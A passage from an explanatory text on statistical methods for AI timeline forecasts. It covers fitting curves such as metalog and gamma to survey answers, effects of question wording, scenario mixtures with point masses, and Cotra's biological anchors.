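The three coefficients enter linearly, so three stated points give three linear equations. For the 18.3-month estimate, the coefficients are 2.907, 0.803 and −0.696. A fourth or fifth stated point each adds another term. The metalog's weakness is that some sets of points have no valid solution, because the formula would make ln T fall as y rises. With three terms and the usual 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, the median must lie between about 17 and 83 percent of the way from L to U on a logarithmic scale. If somebody answers 5, 50 and 60 years, the median is 93 percent of the way, so no three-term metalog of this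 kind fits.

Johnson quantile-parameterized distributions transform a normal variable so that the result matches three given percentiles and stays within a chosen bound. The percentiles must be symmetrical, such as the 10th, 50th and 90th. Interpolation joins the stated points with a smooth rising curve instead of using a fixed formula. It can match any coherent set of points, but somebody still has to choose the tails beyond the outermost ones.

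Here are four of these curves for the same estimate, in months.

| Curve | Stated points matched | 5th percentile | Median | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | 1.7 and 58 | 1.0 | 9.9 | 245 |
| Weibull | 1.7 and 58 | 0.7 | 14.7 | 128 |
| Shifted lognormal | all three | −0.9 | 18.3 | 129 |
| Metalog with a lower bound of zero | all three | 0.7 | 18.3 | 153 |

The metalog is the best choice for this gap because it matches everything the forecasters stated and excludes negative times. Its 99th percentile is no more trustworthy than those of the other curves, because the forecasters stated nothing beyond 58 months.

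### A fitting sequence for 1,223 answers

Someone fitting a curve to one person's estimate has time to try several and look at them, but a survey needs an automatic procedure. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) describe one in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*. In May 2024 they asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults when an AI system would have subjective experience, meaning that it perceives or feels things from its own point of view. Each respondent gave three points, either probabilities for 2024, 2034 and 2100 or the years by which the probability would reach 10, 50 and 90 percent.

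The team had planned to fit gamma distributions but dropped the plan because a gamma usually cannot match three points. Before fitting, they excluded years of 9999 or later, probabilities that fell over time, and sets with fewer than three valid points. They then tried four families of distributions in order and kept the first that fitted.

| Order | Family | Condition for acceptance | Answers fitted |
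|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Metalog with a lower bound of zero | Within 1 year at every point | 812 |
| 2 | Johnson quantile-parameterized (only for respondents who gave years) | Within 1 year at every point | 18 |
| 3 | Mixture of three skew-normal curves | Within 1 percentage point at every point | 90 |
| 4 | Shifted lognormal | Within 1 year at every point | 194 |
| – | None | – | 109 |

The metalog fit two thirds of the answers, and the whole sequence fit 91 percent. This is a clear improvement over forcing every answer into a gamma distribution, but a successful fit is only limited evidence that the curve represents the respondent's beliefs. The skew-normal mixture has twelve parameters, so three points leave it largely undetermined, and its shape between them depends on where the optimization stops. Dreksler and colleagues specify a lower bound of zero for the metalog but mention none for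 the mixture or the shifted lognormal, both of which can assign probability to past dates.

Excluding answers such as 9999, which may mean "practically never", also shifts the overall forecast earlier. The survey asked separately for the chance that AI systems will never have subjective experience, and the researchers' median answer was 10 percent. But respondents who had to name years could not choose "never", and the team warns that this may have made their forecasts too early.

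### The AI Impacts survey

The gamma distributions that the team rejected come mainly from surveys by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, which polled AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 survey. The group wrote to about 18,500 people who had published at one of six leading AI venues in 2022, and 2,778 (15 percent) responded. It offered a $50 reward and described the topic only vaguely to avoid attracting people with strong views.

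All the questions about dates came in two formats, and each participant saw only one. In the fixed-probabilities format, participants stated the number of years until a milestone would have a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of being feasible. In the fixed-years format, they stated the probability that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. One question used 40 years instead of 50, a mistake from an earlier round that the group kept for comparability. Both formats produce three points on F, the first by fixing the heights and the second by fixing the dates.

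Grace and colleagues then removed answers in which the probabilities fell over time, which came from 196 participants. They converted calendar years such as 2033 into numbers of years by subtracting 2023. They replaced "never" and "infinity" with 100 million years, and report that the choice of number did not affect the analysis. This replacement keeps the sceptics in the sample, whereas a cutoff at the year 9999 would remove them.

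Next they fitted a gamma distribution to each participant's three points and averaged the resulting cumulative probabilities at each date. A gamma always reaches 100 percent eventually, even for a participant who thinks the milestone may never arrive. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues fitted gammas to the answers from a similar 2019 survey. They suspect that forcing every curve to 100 percent partly explains why their combined curve rose so steeply, and they advise caution about its distant tail.

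### Squared error and the forgotten third point

*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalyses the 2023 answers with new code and finds that the median gamma fit to the three points is acceptable. When the fit is poor, the gamma curve often passes almost exactly through two of the points and far from the third. For example, one participant gave a 90 percent chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98 percent.

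The cause is the loss function, the measure of misfit that the fitting program minimizes. AI Impacts used the squared error in probabilities,

Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)²,

where pᵢ is the stated probability at point i and qᵢ the fitted one. A curve that is too high at the 90 percent point can never be off by more than 10 percentage points, because probabilities stop at 100. The penalty for ignoring this answer is therefore at most 0.1², or 0.01. The same limit applies to a curve that is too low at the 10 percent point. At the 50 percent point the penalty can reach 0.25. The program therefore has an incentive to get the median right and sacrifice one of the ends, and Adamczewski indeed found that the worst point in these fits was always the 10 or the 90 percent answer.

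He prefers the log loss:

−Σ [pᵢ ln qᵢ + (1 − pᵢ) ln(1 − qᵢ)].

The log loss is smallest when q equals p, and it grows without limit as q approaches 0 or 1 while p does not. Under squared error, the fitted 99.98 percent is as bad as fitting 60 percent where the participant stated 50. Under log loss, it is as bad as fitting about 90 percent where the participant stated 50. Log loss reflects the seriousness of the mistake much better, since the fitted curve almost eliminates a one-in-ten chance of a very long wait.

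Fitting with log loss removes the extreme misses, but a gamma distribution has only two parameters, so it generally cannot pass through three stated points. Adamczewski therefore fitted interpolation-based curves that he calls flexible distributions, which pass through any number of stated points and can have an upper or lower bound. He developed them for MakeDistribution, a tool with a paid programming interface. He keeps the algorithm private but published the curves fitted to the survey. He also tried the Weibull distribution and the generalized gamma, which has three parameters but in his experiments still could not match every set of three points.

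Adamczewski rates the effect of switching to flexible distributions on the combined forecast as minimal, and the choice of loss function mattered about as little. He writes that he does not fully understand why, given how bad some of the fits are. Part of the reason must be the same 10-point ceiling that causes the bad fits. He judges that squared error produces extremely poor fits for somewhat more than 15 percent of the data. If 15 percent of the curves were too high by the full 10 points at the same date, the average would move by only 1.5 points, and in practice the bad fits miss at different dates and in both directions.

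So the choice of curve matters a great deal to anybody who wants to know what one participant believes, and very little to the average of a thousand participants. A forecast like FutureSearch's, with one set of numbers for each gap, is in the first position. (How to average the participants is a separate choice with larger effects, and the section on pooling takes it up.)

### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

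The format of the question affects the forecast much more than the choice of curve does. In 2023 the survey asked about "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast had a median of 17 years among participants asked to state years and 34 years among those asked to state probabilities. Grace and colleagues assigned the formats at random, so differences between the two groups of researchers are unlikely to explain the gap.

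The effect is already visible in the raw answers, before anybody fits a curve. Adamczewski tabulates the median response to each question:

| Format | Question | Median response |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed probabilities | Years until a 10% chance | 5 |
| Fixed probabilities | Years until a 50% chance | 20 |
| Fixed probabilities | Years until a 90% chance | 50 |
| Fixed years | Chance within 10 years | 10% |
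| Fixed years | Chance within 20 years | 30% |
| Fixed years | Chance within 40 years | 50% |

At 20 years, one half of the sample is at 50 percent and the other at 30 percent. The halves also differed on narrower questions. The median participant in the fixed-years format gave a 50 percent chance that retail sales jobs would be automated by 2043. In the other format, only about 15 percent of participants put the 50 percent date in 2043 or later.

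Zhang and colleagues measured the effect with a regression on 289 respondents to their 2019 survey, and wrote that the fixed-probabilities format made timelines 57 percent shorter. This figure seems to be a mistake. Their table gives an effect of −0.570 on the logarithm of the time, and e^(−0.570) is 0.57, so the timelines were 57 percent as long, or 43 percent shorter. With a standard error of 0.195, the 95 percent confidence interval for the reduction is about 17 to 61 percent. They also ask anyone citing the result to mention that it would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of variables they tested. The result would be weak evidence on its own, but the experiments by AI Impacts found an effect in the same direction in every round up to 2023.

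The survey on subjective experience complicates the picture. Dreksler and colleagues found no significant difference between the formats in the median date. But their fitted curves had different shapes. These are the average probabilities for the AI researchers:

| By the year | Fixed dates | Fixed probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18% | 4% |
| 2034 | 36% | 26% |
| 2050 | 49% | 52% |
| 2080 | 61% | 70% |

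The curves cross around 2050, so comparing medians shows no difference, but the probability of a very early date differs by a factor of nearly five. The choice of dates may explain some of this gap. Asking about 2024 invited respondents to consider whether such systems already existed, and some gave that a substantial probability.

Nobody knows which format produces better forecasts, so Grace and colleagues gave the two equal weight. That is fair, but the combined median then depends on a decision about questionnaire design as well as on what researchers think about AI.

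### Tasks and occupations

The survey's dates for automating all tasks and all occupations are even further apart, although the two look like the same event. An occupation consists of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too. A coherent forecaster should therefore give the automation of all occupations at least as high a probability at every date as the automation of all tasks, but participants gave it a lower probability in every round.

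| Survey | 50 percent date, all tasks | 50 percent date, all occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The date of 2138 is based on the 122 years reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which presents the first round. The figures for December 2024 come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the fourth round. AI Impacts published that round only in September 2026, when even the newest answers were more than 18 months old. Portfolio notes that the survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues the survey samples.

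The definitions in both the occupations and tasks questions tell participants to "think feasibility, not adoption", so the occupations question does not ask about employers actually deploying the machines, though people sometimes describe it that way. Grace and colleagues suspect that some participants thought of adoption anyway, or took occupations, but not tasks, to include physical work. They also note that participants in the occupations group first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job that would be among the last to be automated, which may have made full automation seem more remote. Another difference they point to is that only the tasks question told participants to assume that science continues without major disruption.

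The missing assumption is unlikely to explain the whole gap. When Adamczewski reran the original method, the combined curve for tasks reached 80 percent in 2110, the same year the curve for occupations reached 50 percent. For fear of disruption alone to explain this difference, participants would have to assign at least a 37.5 percent chance to a disruption that prevents full automation until after 2110 (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5). That is a high probability to attribute to participants who were not asked about disruption.

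No method of curve fitting can correct these effects of wording, because a fit takes the stated points as given. The gap between tasks and occupations is already present in the raw answers. In the fixed-probabilities format, the median participant gave a 50 percent chance that all tasks would be automated within 20 years, and the same chance that all occupations would be automated within 70 years.

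Adamczewski responds by treating tasks and occupations as two versions of one question and combining them with equal weight. His preferred analysis puts the 50 percent date at 2073. He combines them partly because publishing the two results separately had not kept readers from picking one. Of seven articles he found that cited either result, six mentioned only the earlier date, for tasks, and one mentioned both. But 2073 is a compromise between two incompatible sets of answers, and it would have been different if the survey had used a third wording. He concedes that a purist might call expert opinion on the subject unstable or undefined instead of saying that experts disagree. The two separate dates are more informative than the combined one for judging how much these surveys can support.

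The survey's participants each typed numbers in only one format and never saw the curve later fitted to them. A single forecaster can answer in both formats, for example by stating the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles and then, without looking back, the probabilities for 10, 20 and 40 years. If the six points do not lie on one rising curve, the forecaster has to decide which answers to change before fitting a curve, because a program that minimizes squared error or log loss will resolve the conflict regardless of the reasons behind the answers.

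## Combining scenarios with point masses and lognormal branches

A fitted curve treats an uncertain time as one quantity with one spread, but forecasters often think in scenarios. The next step may be trivial, may be a matter of engineering, or may need a discovery that nobody has made. Estimating a time for each scenario is usually easier than guessing one range that covers them all. A mixture combines the scenarios, or branches, into one distribution.

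It averages their cumulative probabilities Fᵢ(t) by their weights wᵢ:

F(t) = Σ wᵢFᵢ(t).

A lognormal branch contributes wᵢ · Φ((ln t − μᵢ)/σᵢ). A point mass at c contributes its whole weight from c onwards.

A simulation gets the same result if each run picks a branch at random, using the weights as probabilities, and then draws a time from that branch alone. Over many runs, the share of times at or below t approaches F(t). Drawing a time from every branch in each run and averaging them by weight gives the right mean but the wrong distribution, because each run then blends scenarios that cannot all be true.

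### What makes branches usable

The weights must add up to 100 percent, and the branches must exclude one another and cover every possibility. Suppose a forecaster gives 50 percent to "the milestone needs more computing power" and 50 percent to "it needs a new algorithm". These weights add up correctly, but if the milestone needs both, it is unclear which branch's time applies. The list also leaves out the case where it needs neither, which is where the shortest times are likely to be. The forecaster should replace the two branches with four: more computing power only, a new algorithm only, both, and neither.

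A list of scenarios that covers every possibility usually needs a leftover branch for whatever the forecaster has not thought of. Giving that branch a time is hard, but omitting it amounts to giving it a probability of zero.

Each time estimate must also be conditional on its branch. A forecaster who expects 1 to 20 years overall should not write 1 to 20 years in every branch, because the mixture would simply return the same range. Inside a branch, the forecaster assumes that the scenario is true and asks how long the milestone would then take. The resulting ranges are usually narrower than the overall one, and the differences between branches supply the rest of the spread. For the logarithm of the time, this is exact:

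total variance = Σ wᵢσᵢ² + Σ wᵢ(μᵢ − m)²,

where m is the weighted average of the μᵢ. The first sum is the average variance within the branches and the second is the variance between them.

### From superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher

Kokotajlo and Lifland used branches to estimate the human-only time from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher. They distinguish these cases:

| Case | Weight | Time | μ | σ |
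|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The first superhuman coder is already a superhuman AI researcher, or very close | 15% | 0 years | – | – |
| 2a. Training the missing skills takes no more computing power than training the coder did | 25% | 1 to 4 years | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| 2b. Training the missing skills would take more computing power | 30% | 2 to 15 years | 1.70 | 0.79 |
| 3. The gap is a scientific problem | 30% | 2 to 15 years | 1.70 | 0.79 |

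The ranges are 80 percent intervals of lognormals, and the last two columns give the parameters that follow from them.

Case 1 rests mainly on the argument that people are bad at predicting which skills will be hard for machines. Kokotajlo and Lifland cite Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers often struggle with tasks humans find easy and do well at tasks humans find hard. An AI trained to code might pick up research skills by generalizing. Great scientists might also differ from great engineers mostly in knowledge, rather than in habits such as planning or noticing when they are stuck.

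In case 2, the coder lacks skills it was never trained in, so engineers have to build new training environments. In these, the AI might manage a team of superhuman coders, replicate a paper or predict the result of an experiment before it runs. If the new environments need no more compute than the old ones, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that designing, building and testing them would take 1 to 4 years. The new tasks might instead be much larger, such as research projects that take teams of AIs years of subjective time. With fixed hardware, the company would then have to wait until better algorithms made the training feasible, which explains the longer range in case 2b.

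In case 3, better training environments are not enough. Research may require learning from little data, an ability that might depend on the AI's basic design. Research may also be so much harder to judge than code that the company needs new training methods. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect such a barrier to take years but not decades to overcome. They cite as precedent the progress in game-playing AIs from AlphaGo to EfficientZero, which took about a decade.

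The cases exclude one another reasonably well, because case 3 applies when tinkering with training environments fails. They also cover every possibility, since case 3 includes any "other limitation". But this means that the leftover possibilities are given case 3's range of 2 to 15 years, and the four branches together give a chance of only about one in 700 that the step takes more than 50 years. That is very confident for a scientific problem that humans have to solve without AI help or more hardware, and one historical precedent is weak evidence for it. Adding a separate branch for a much longer delay, even with a weight of 3 percent, would have raised that chance by a factor of twenty.

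The weights are also conditional, because the whole forecast assumes that a company has a superhuman coder in March 2027. Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that most barriers to a superhuman researcher in 2027 would also have prevented the coder, so the assumption already excludes them. Someone who expects the coder in 2035 cannot simply copy the weights, because a world where the coder takes that long may contain more of these barriers.

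### The exact mixture

Cases 2b and 3 have the same distribution, so they act as one branch with a weight of 60 percent. This is the calculation at a few times:

| Time | Case 1 (15%) | Case 2a (25%) | Cases 2b and 3 (60%) | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 15.0% |
| 1 year | 100% | 10% | 1.5% | 18.4% |
| 2 years | 100% | 50% | 10% | 33.5% |
| 5 years | 100% | 95% | 45% | 66.1% |
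| 10 years | 100% | 99.9% | 78% | 86.6% |
| 20 years | 100% | 100% | 95% | 97.0% |

At 2 years, for example, F is 0.15 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.335.

No formula gives the percentiles of a mixture directly, but you can find them quickly by trial and error. F is 47.6 percent at 3 years, 58.2 percent at 4, and almost exactly 50 percent at 3.2, so the median is about 3.2 years. The 90th percentile is 11.7 years. The 10th percentile is zero, because F jumps from 0 to 15 percent at time zero.

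A simulation with 10,000 runs would estimate the 13.4 percent chance of a time over 10 years with a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points. Averaging the branches' draws, the mistake described earlier, would keep the mean at 5.1 years but reduce the standard deviation from 6.2 years to 2.9, and no run would give a time of zero.

Kokotajlo and Lifland kept the 15 percent at zero and replaced the rest of the mixture with the lognormal of 1.5 to 10 years. The table compares this lognormal with the exact mixture. The last column shows a different lognormal, chosen so that the logarithm of the time has the same mean and variance as in the mixture. All figures assume that the time is not zero.

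| Given a nonzero time | Published summary | Exact mixture | Lognormal with matched logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 1.5 years | 1.4 years | 1.4 years |
| Median | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 4.1 years |
| 90th percentile | 10 years | 12.7 years | 12.2 years |
| Mean | 5.1 years | 5.9 years | 5.9 years |
| Chance of less than 1 year | 3.4% | 4.0% | 5.0% |
| Chance of more than 10 years | 10% | 16% | 15% |
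| Chance of more than 20 years | 1.3% | 3.5% | 3.2% |

The published summary has the right median, but its right tail is too thin. Using the matched lognormal would avoid most of this error, since it is nearly as good as the mixture except below one year.

The matching uses the weights without case 1, which are 25/85 = 0.294 and 60/85 = 0.706. The mean of the logarithm is therefore 0.294 × 0.69 + 0.706 × 1.70 = 1.40. The variance is 0.52 within the branches and 0.21 between them, for a total of 0.73. This gives a σ of 0.86, compared with 0.74 in the published summary.

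Kokotajlo and Lifland say only that they approximated the mixture with a lognormal. Taking a weighted average of the branches' bounds on a logarithmic scale gives a range of 1.6 to 10.2 years and a median of 4.1, very close to what they published. Whether or not they used this method, it omits the variance between branches. The published range would be about right if all branches had the same median.

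A later passage of the same forecast puts the 90th percentile for a nonzero time at 20 years instead of 10. Neither figure follows from the branches. The mixture gives a 3.5 percent chance of a time longer than 20 years, but that chance would have to be 10 percent for 20 years to be the 90th percentile.

### When one curve is good enough

The approximation hardly affects the main result. If the speedup from AI rises exponentially from fivefold to twenty-five-fold with the share of the work completed, the calendar time is almost exactly a tenth of the human-only time. Including the 15 percent at zero, the published summary then has a median of 0.33 years and a 90th percentile of 0.93, close to the 0.3 and 0.95 from Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation. The exact mixture gives 0.32 and 1.17. Using it leaves the median date for the superhuman AI researcher in July 2027 and moves the end of the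 80 percent interval from March to about May 2028. Those two months matter little for a scenario built around the median. The approximation matters more for estimating how likely a slow step is, because the probability of more than 10 human-only years is 8.5 percent in the published summary and 13.4 percent in the exact mixture.

A single curve works tolerably here because the branches overlap. The medians of cases 2a and 2b are 2 and 5.5 years, and both ranges include 2 to 4 years. When branches are far apart, a single curve puts substantial probability where the forecaster sees almost none. Suppose a milestone takes 1 to 3 years if current methods suffice and 20 to 60 years if they don't, with equal weights and lognormal branches. The mixture gives the milestone a 0.7 percent chance of arriving between years 5 and 12. A single lognormal with the same mean and variance in logarithms gives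 it a 22 percent chance, and its median of 7.7 years falls between the two ranges.

Even the exact median is a poor summary of such a forecast. The median is 3.1 years with 55 percent on the fast branch and 19.6 years with 45 percent. Two people who agree about both scenarios and almost agree about their weights would therefore publish medians more than sixteen years apart. Reporting the branches and their weights is better here than reporting any single date.

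Point masses cause similar jumps. If the weight of case 1 fell from 15 to 5 percent and the slow branches gained the difference, the median would rise only from 3.2 to 3.8 years. The 10th percentile would jump from zero to 1.1 years, because the mass at zero would no longer reach 10 percent. An 80 percent interval that starts at zero therefore doesn't show whether the forecaster gave 10 percent or 40 percent to an immediate arrival. Four FutureSearch forecasters, who also estimated the step for *AI 2027*, had an aggregate calendar-time interval of 0 to 2.1 years, with a median of 0.55. These figures alone show only that they gave at least about 10 percent to no delay or a very short one.

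The point mass is an approximation. Case 1 includes coders that are "very close" to being superhuman researchers, for which the true time would be short but not zero. This difference is negligible on a scale of years. If the question were whether the company would have a month to react, a narrow distribution over days and weeks would be better.

Keeping the branches separate also helps when a single curve fits well. Cases 2b and 3 have identical times, but different news would change them. A large increase in hardware would shorten the time in case 2b and might do little for case 3. Weight also shifts from fast branches to slow ones as time passes, and a forecaster can calculate that shift only if the branches are still separate.

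The group has since dropped this list of cases. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) instead simulates the time between full coding automation and a superhuman AI researcher. That time depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good the AIs' judgment about experiments is at the start, and how fast that judgment improves. The second input reflects the reasoning behind case 1, since AIs that start with better research judgment need less time. The simulation's inputs are closer to things people can measure, but the list of cases let anybody see which belief produced which part of the result.

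### Giving probability to "never"

A point mass at zero moves probability to the start of the distribution. Many forecasts also need one at the far end, because the milestone may arrive after the last date the question covers, or never.

Suppose w₀ is the probability of an immediate arrival, w∞ the probability of "never", and G the distribution of the time in all other cases. To find the time by which F reaches a level y, the forecaster looks up the level

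(y − w₀) / (1 − w₀ − w∞)

in G. For the median of the step above, this is (0.50 − 0.15)/0.85, or 41 percent. If y is larger than 1 − w∞, the level exceeds 100 percent and the percentile does not exist as a date. A forecast with 20 percent on "never" has a median but no 90th percentile.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) presents a forecast with this structure. The institute regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record on earlier forecasting questions. In April and May 2026, it asked them for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. It then asked what year this would happen, if it happens before 2100.

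The definition required the AI to be commercially available. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks. It also had to cost at most five times as much to run as the human labor.

The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that the panel will agree before 2100. Given that it does, the median year was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. The Forecasting Research Institute states the condition in its text, but the heading above the result leaves it out, and a hurried reader will take 2050 for the plain median. Multiplying by 80 percent gives a rather different forecast:

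| By the end of | If agreed AGI comes before 2100 | Unconditional |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The unconditional median is the year when the conditional probability reaches 0.5/0.8, or 62.5 percent. Linear interpolation between the answers for 2050 and 2065 gives about 2057, seven years later than the headline figure. Superforecasters also gave 80 percent, but their conditional median was 2047, so their unconditional probability by that year is likewise about 40 percent.

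#### Multiplying medians

These products are only approximate, because 80 percent and 2050 are medians over many people, and the same person may not have given both answers. Each expert's own product is the relevant figure, and the median of those products can differ from the product of the medians. The three imaginary panels below have three members each. The first percentage is the chance of agreed AGI before 2100, and the second is the chance that it comes by 2050 if it comes before 2100.

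| Panel | One member | Another member | The remaining member | Median product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% × 90% = 86% | 80% × 50% = 40% | 30% × 10% = 3% | 40% |
| B | 95% × 50% = 48% | 80% × 90% = 72% | 30% × 10% = 3% | 48% |
| C | 95% × 50% = 48% | 80% × 20% = 16% | 40% × 90% = 36% | 36% |

Every panel has medians of 80 and 50 percent, but the median chance of agreed AGI by 2050 ranges from 36 to 48 percent.

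The problem is not trivial, because the experts on the real panel hold different views. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, an earlier white paper on the same survey, that disagreement between experts accounts for roughly half of the total variation in forecasts across all questions. Uncertainty within each expert's own forecast accounts for the other half.

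Multiplying the medians is exact in panel A, where members who are more confident that AGI will come also expect it sooner. The real panel probably resembles A more than C, since an expert who thinks current methods are nearly sufficient has reason to give high answers to both questions. So 40 percent is a sensible estimate from the published medians. Anyone who has the individual answers can do better by multiplying each expert's two answers and then taking the median of the results.

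#### Why the mean disappears

A forecast that puts any probability on "never" has no finite mean, because even 1 percent of an infinite time is infinite. To avoid this, simulation code often replaces "never" with a large number, such as the 100 million years that Grace and colleagues used in their survey analysis. Percentiles below that number are unaffected, but the mean depends almost entirely on the number chosen. If 20 percent of runs are set to 100 million years, for example, the mean is more than 20 million years.

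The panel's remaining 20 percent includes "never", but also AGI in the 22nd century and AGI that exists before 2100 but fails to convince half of the panel, so the mean is unknown rather than infinite. If the dates before 2100 average about 2053, which fits the stated quartiles, and the rest average about 2150, the overall mean is 2072. If the rest average about 2500, it is 2142. Nobody asked the panel anything that could decide between these, so the forecast is best written with F at 80 percent in 2100 and unspecified after that.

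A forecaster can still give a mean conditional on arrival before 2100, as long as they state the condition with it. But this mean can be misleading, because it gets earlier when a forecaster becomes more pessimistic and moves some probability from late this century to after 2100.

#### Moving the tail into "never"

Some models include a point mass at "never" for computational reasons. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) studies how households save today if they expect transformative AI, which would greatly accelerate economic growth and replace human labor. The model requires a probability of arrival for each future year. These probabilities can add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that transformative AI never arrives.

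The yearly probabilities come from a mixture. The model assumes that transformative AI requires n breakthroughs and that each month there is some chance of making one. Nobody knows how hard the breakthroughs are, so the monthly chance is random and follows a beta distribution, a flexible distribution over values between 0 and 1. The number of breakthroughs is also random. Each combination of a number and a monthly chance is in effect a branch with its own distribution of waiting times, and the model averages over all of them. This is convenient for someone who has views about how many breakthroughs are missing but none about dates.

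Maresca then cuts the distribution off at 60 years to keep the computation feasible and moves the remaining probability to "never". The effect is larger when the tail is thick, as it can be in mixtures of this kind. In a simple case, a single breakthrough has a chance p of happening each month, with p drawn from the density 120(1 − p)¹¹⁹. The probability that it has not happened after t months is 120/(120 + t). The median is 10 years, yet 14 percent of the probability lies beyond year 60, because some draws of p are tiny. The cutoff would turn this 14 percent into "never", although in the untruncated model the breakthrough always happens eventually.

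In Maresca's model, "never" includes transformative AI that arrives after 60 years. A footnote explains that it may also include a world where AGI exists but does not radically alter the economy. Neither is a problem for studying how expectations affect interest rates today, as long as arrivals after 60 years have little influence on those rates. But the probability of "never" partly reflects the model's computational limit, so it is not purely a belief about AI.

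The opposite mistake is to represent a possible stall with an enormous upper bound. For their last step, from superintelligent AI researcher to artificial superintelligence, Kokotajlo and Lifland give an upper bound of a million years of human-only work. They think this is probably too high but find it conceivable that progress would slow dramatically without more computing power for training. A separate branch for a stall, with its own weight, would represent that belief directly. The 90th percentile for the arrival of superintelligence might still be later than 2100, as it is in their forecast, but readers would know why, and the rest of the distribution could be much narrower.

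### Cotra's biological anchors

The best-known AI forecast built from weighted hypotheses is older than any of these. In 2020, Open Philanthropy, a large foundation, asked its senior researcher Ajeya Cotra when human-level AI would arrive, as Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* recounts. Her branches are hypotheses about how much computation, rather than how much time, it would take to train a "transformative model" with 2020 algorithms. Such a model would have an impact at least as profound as the Industrial Revolution. Each hypothesis is anchored to a fact about biology. Epoch AI's summary of her report, *Grokking Bioanchors*, gives these weights, along with medians in FLOP (single arithmetic operations).

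| Hypothesis | Median training requirement | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime: what a human brain computes from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ FLOP | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³² FLOP | 15% |
| Genome: as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ FLOP | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁷ FLOP | 20% |
| Evolution: everything that nervous systems have computed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ FLOP | 10% |
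| All of these are much too low | – | 10% |

The neural network hypotheses assume a model about as powerful as the brain, with a typical number of parameters for such a network. They differ in the "horizon", which is roughly how much data it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. The short horizon runs from 1 to 1,000 seconds of subjective time, the medium horizon from 1,000 to 1 million seconds, and the long horizon from 1 million to 1 billion seconds. These branches are mutually exclusive because they are adjoining ranges of a single quantity.

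To get from computation to dates, Cotra projected how much training computation somebody could afford in each year. The projection combined cheaper hardware, better algorithms and higher spending. If Gᵢ is the distribution of the requirement under hypothesis i, and Cᵢ(y) is the affordable computation in year y, adjusted for better algorithms, then

F(y) = Σ wᵢGᵢ(Cᵢ(y)).

As the affordable amount of compute rises, it exceeds more of the anchors. Epoch AI reports cumulative probabilities of about 8 percent before 2030, 47 percent before 2050 and 78 percent before 2100, with a median of 2052.

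#### The last 10 percent

The weights on the named hypotheses add up to 90 percent. Cotra assigned the other 10 percent to the possibility that all of them greatly underestimate the requirement. This 10 percent has no distribution, so it counts as "never" within the forecast period, and F cannot exceed 90 percent. In 2100, F is still 22 percentage points short of 100 percent. Ten of those points come from this possibility, and the other 12 come from the named hypotheses, in cases where the required computation is still unaffordable.

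Dividing the probabilities by 0.9 shows what the forecast would be if one of the anchors were certain to be right. The chance of arrival before 2100 rises from 78 to 87 percent, but the median moves only from 2052 to about 2049. Leaving 10 percent unassigned therefore affects the probability of a very late arrival much more than it affects the median.

The reserve covers only requirements above the anchors. According to Epoch AI's summary, Cotra thought the model gave too much probability to early dates, because unforeseen bottlenecks such as regulation could cause delays. She also thought it gave too little to late dates, because researchers would probably find other routes by then. The second point is a reason not to treat the reserve as "never", since by 2100 a different kind of AI might well have made the estimates based on 2020 algorithms irrelevant.

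#### Rival hypotheses or separate evidence

Roodman, who reviewed the report, objected to its weighting. He wanted to impose a "restriction that the various frameworks agree", which in practice means multiplying their densities. In a discussion of *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter replied that multiplying would be right if the anchors were different sources of information about the same quantity, but that they aren't.

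The choice between a mixture and a product makes a large difference when the anchors are far apart. Suppose one anchor puts the requirement at 10²⁸ FLOP and another at 10⁴¹, each with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude. A mixture has two peaks, one at each value. Multiplying the two normal curves over the exponent gives a single peak at 10³⁴·⁵, with a standard deviation of 1.4 orders of magnitude. The product therefore concentrates probability around a value that is more than three of the anchors' own standard deviations from either estimate.

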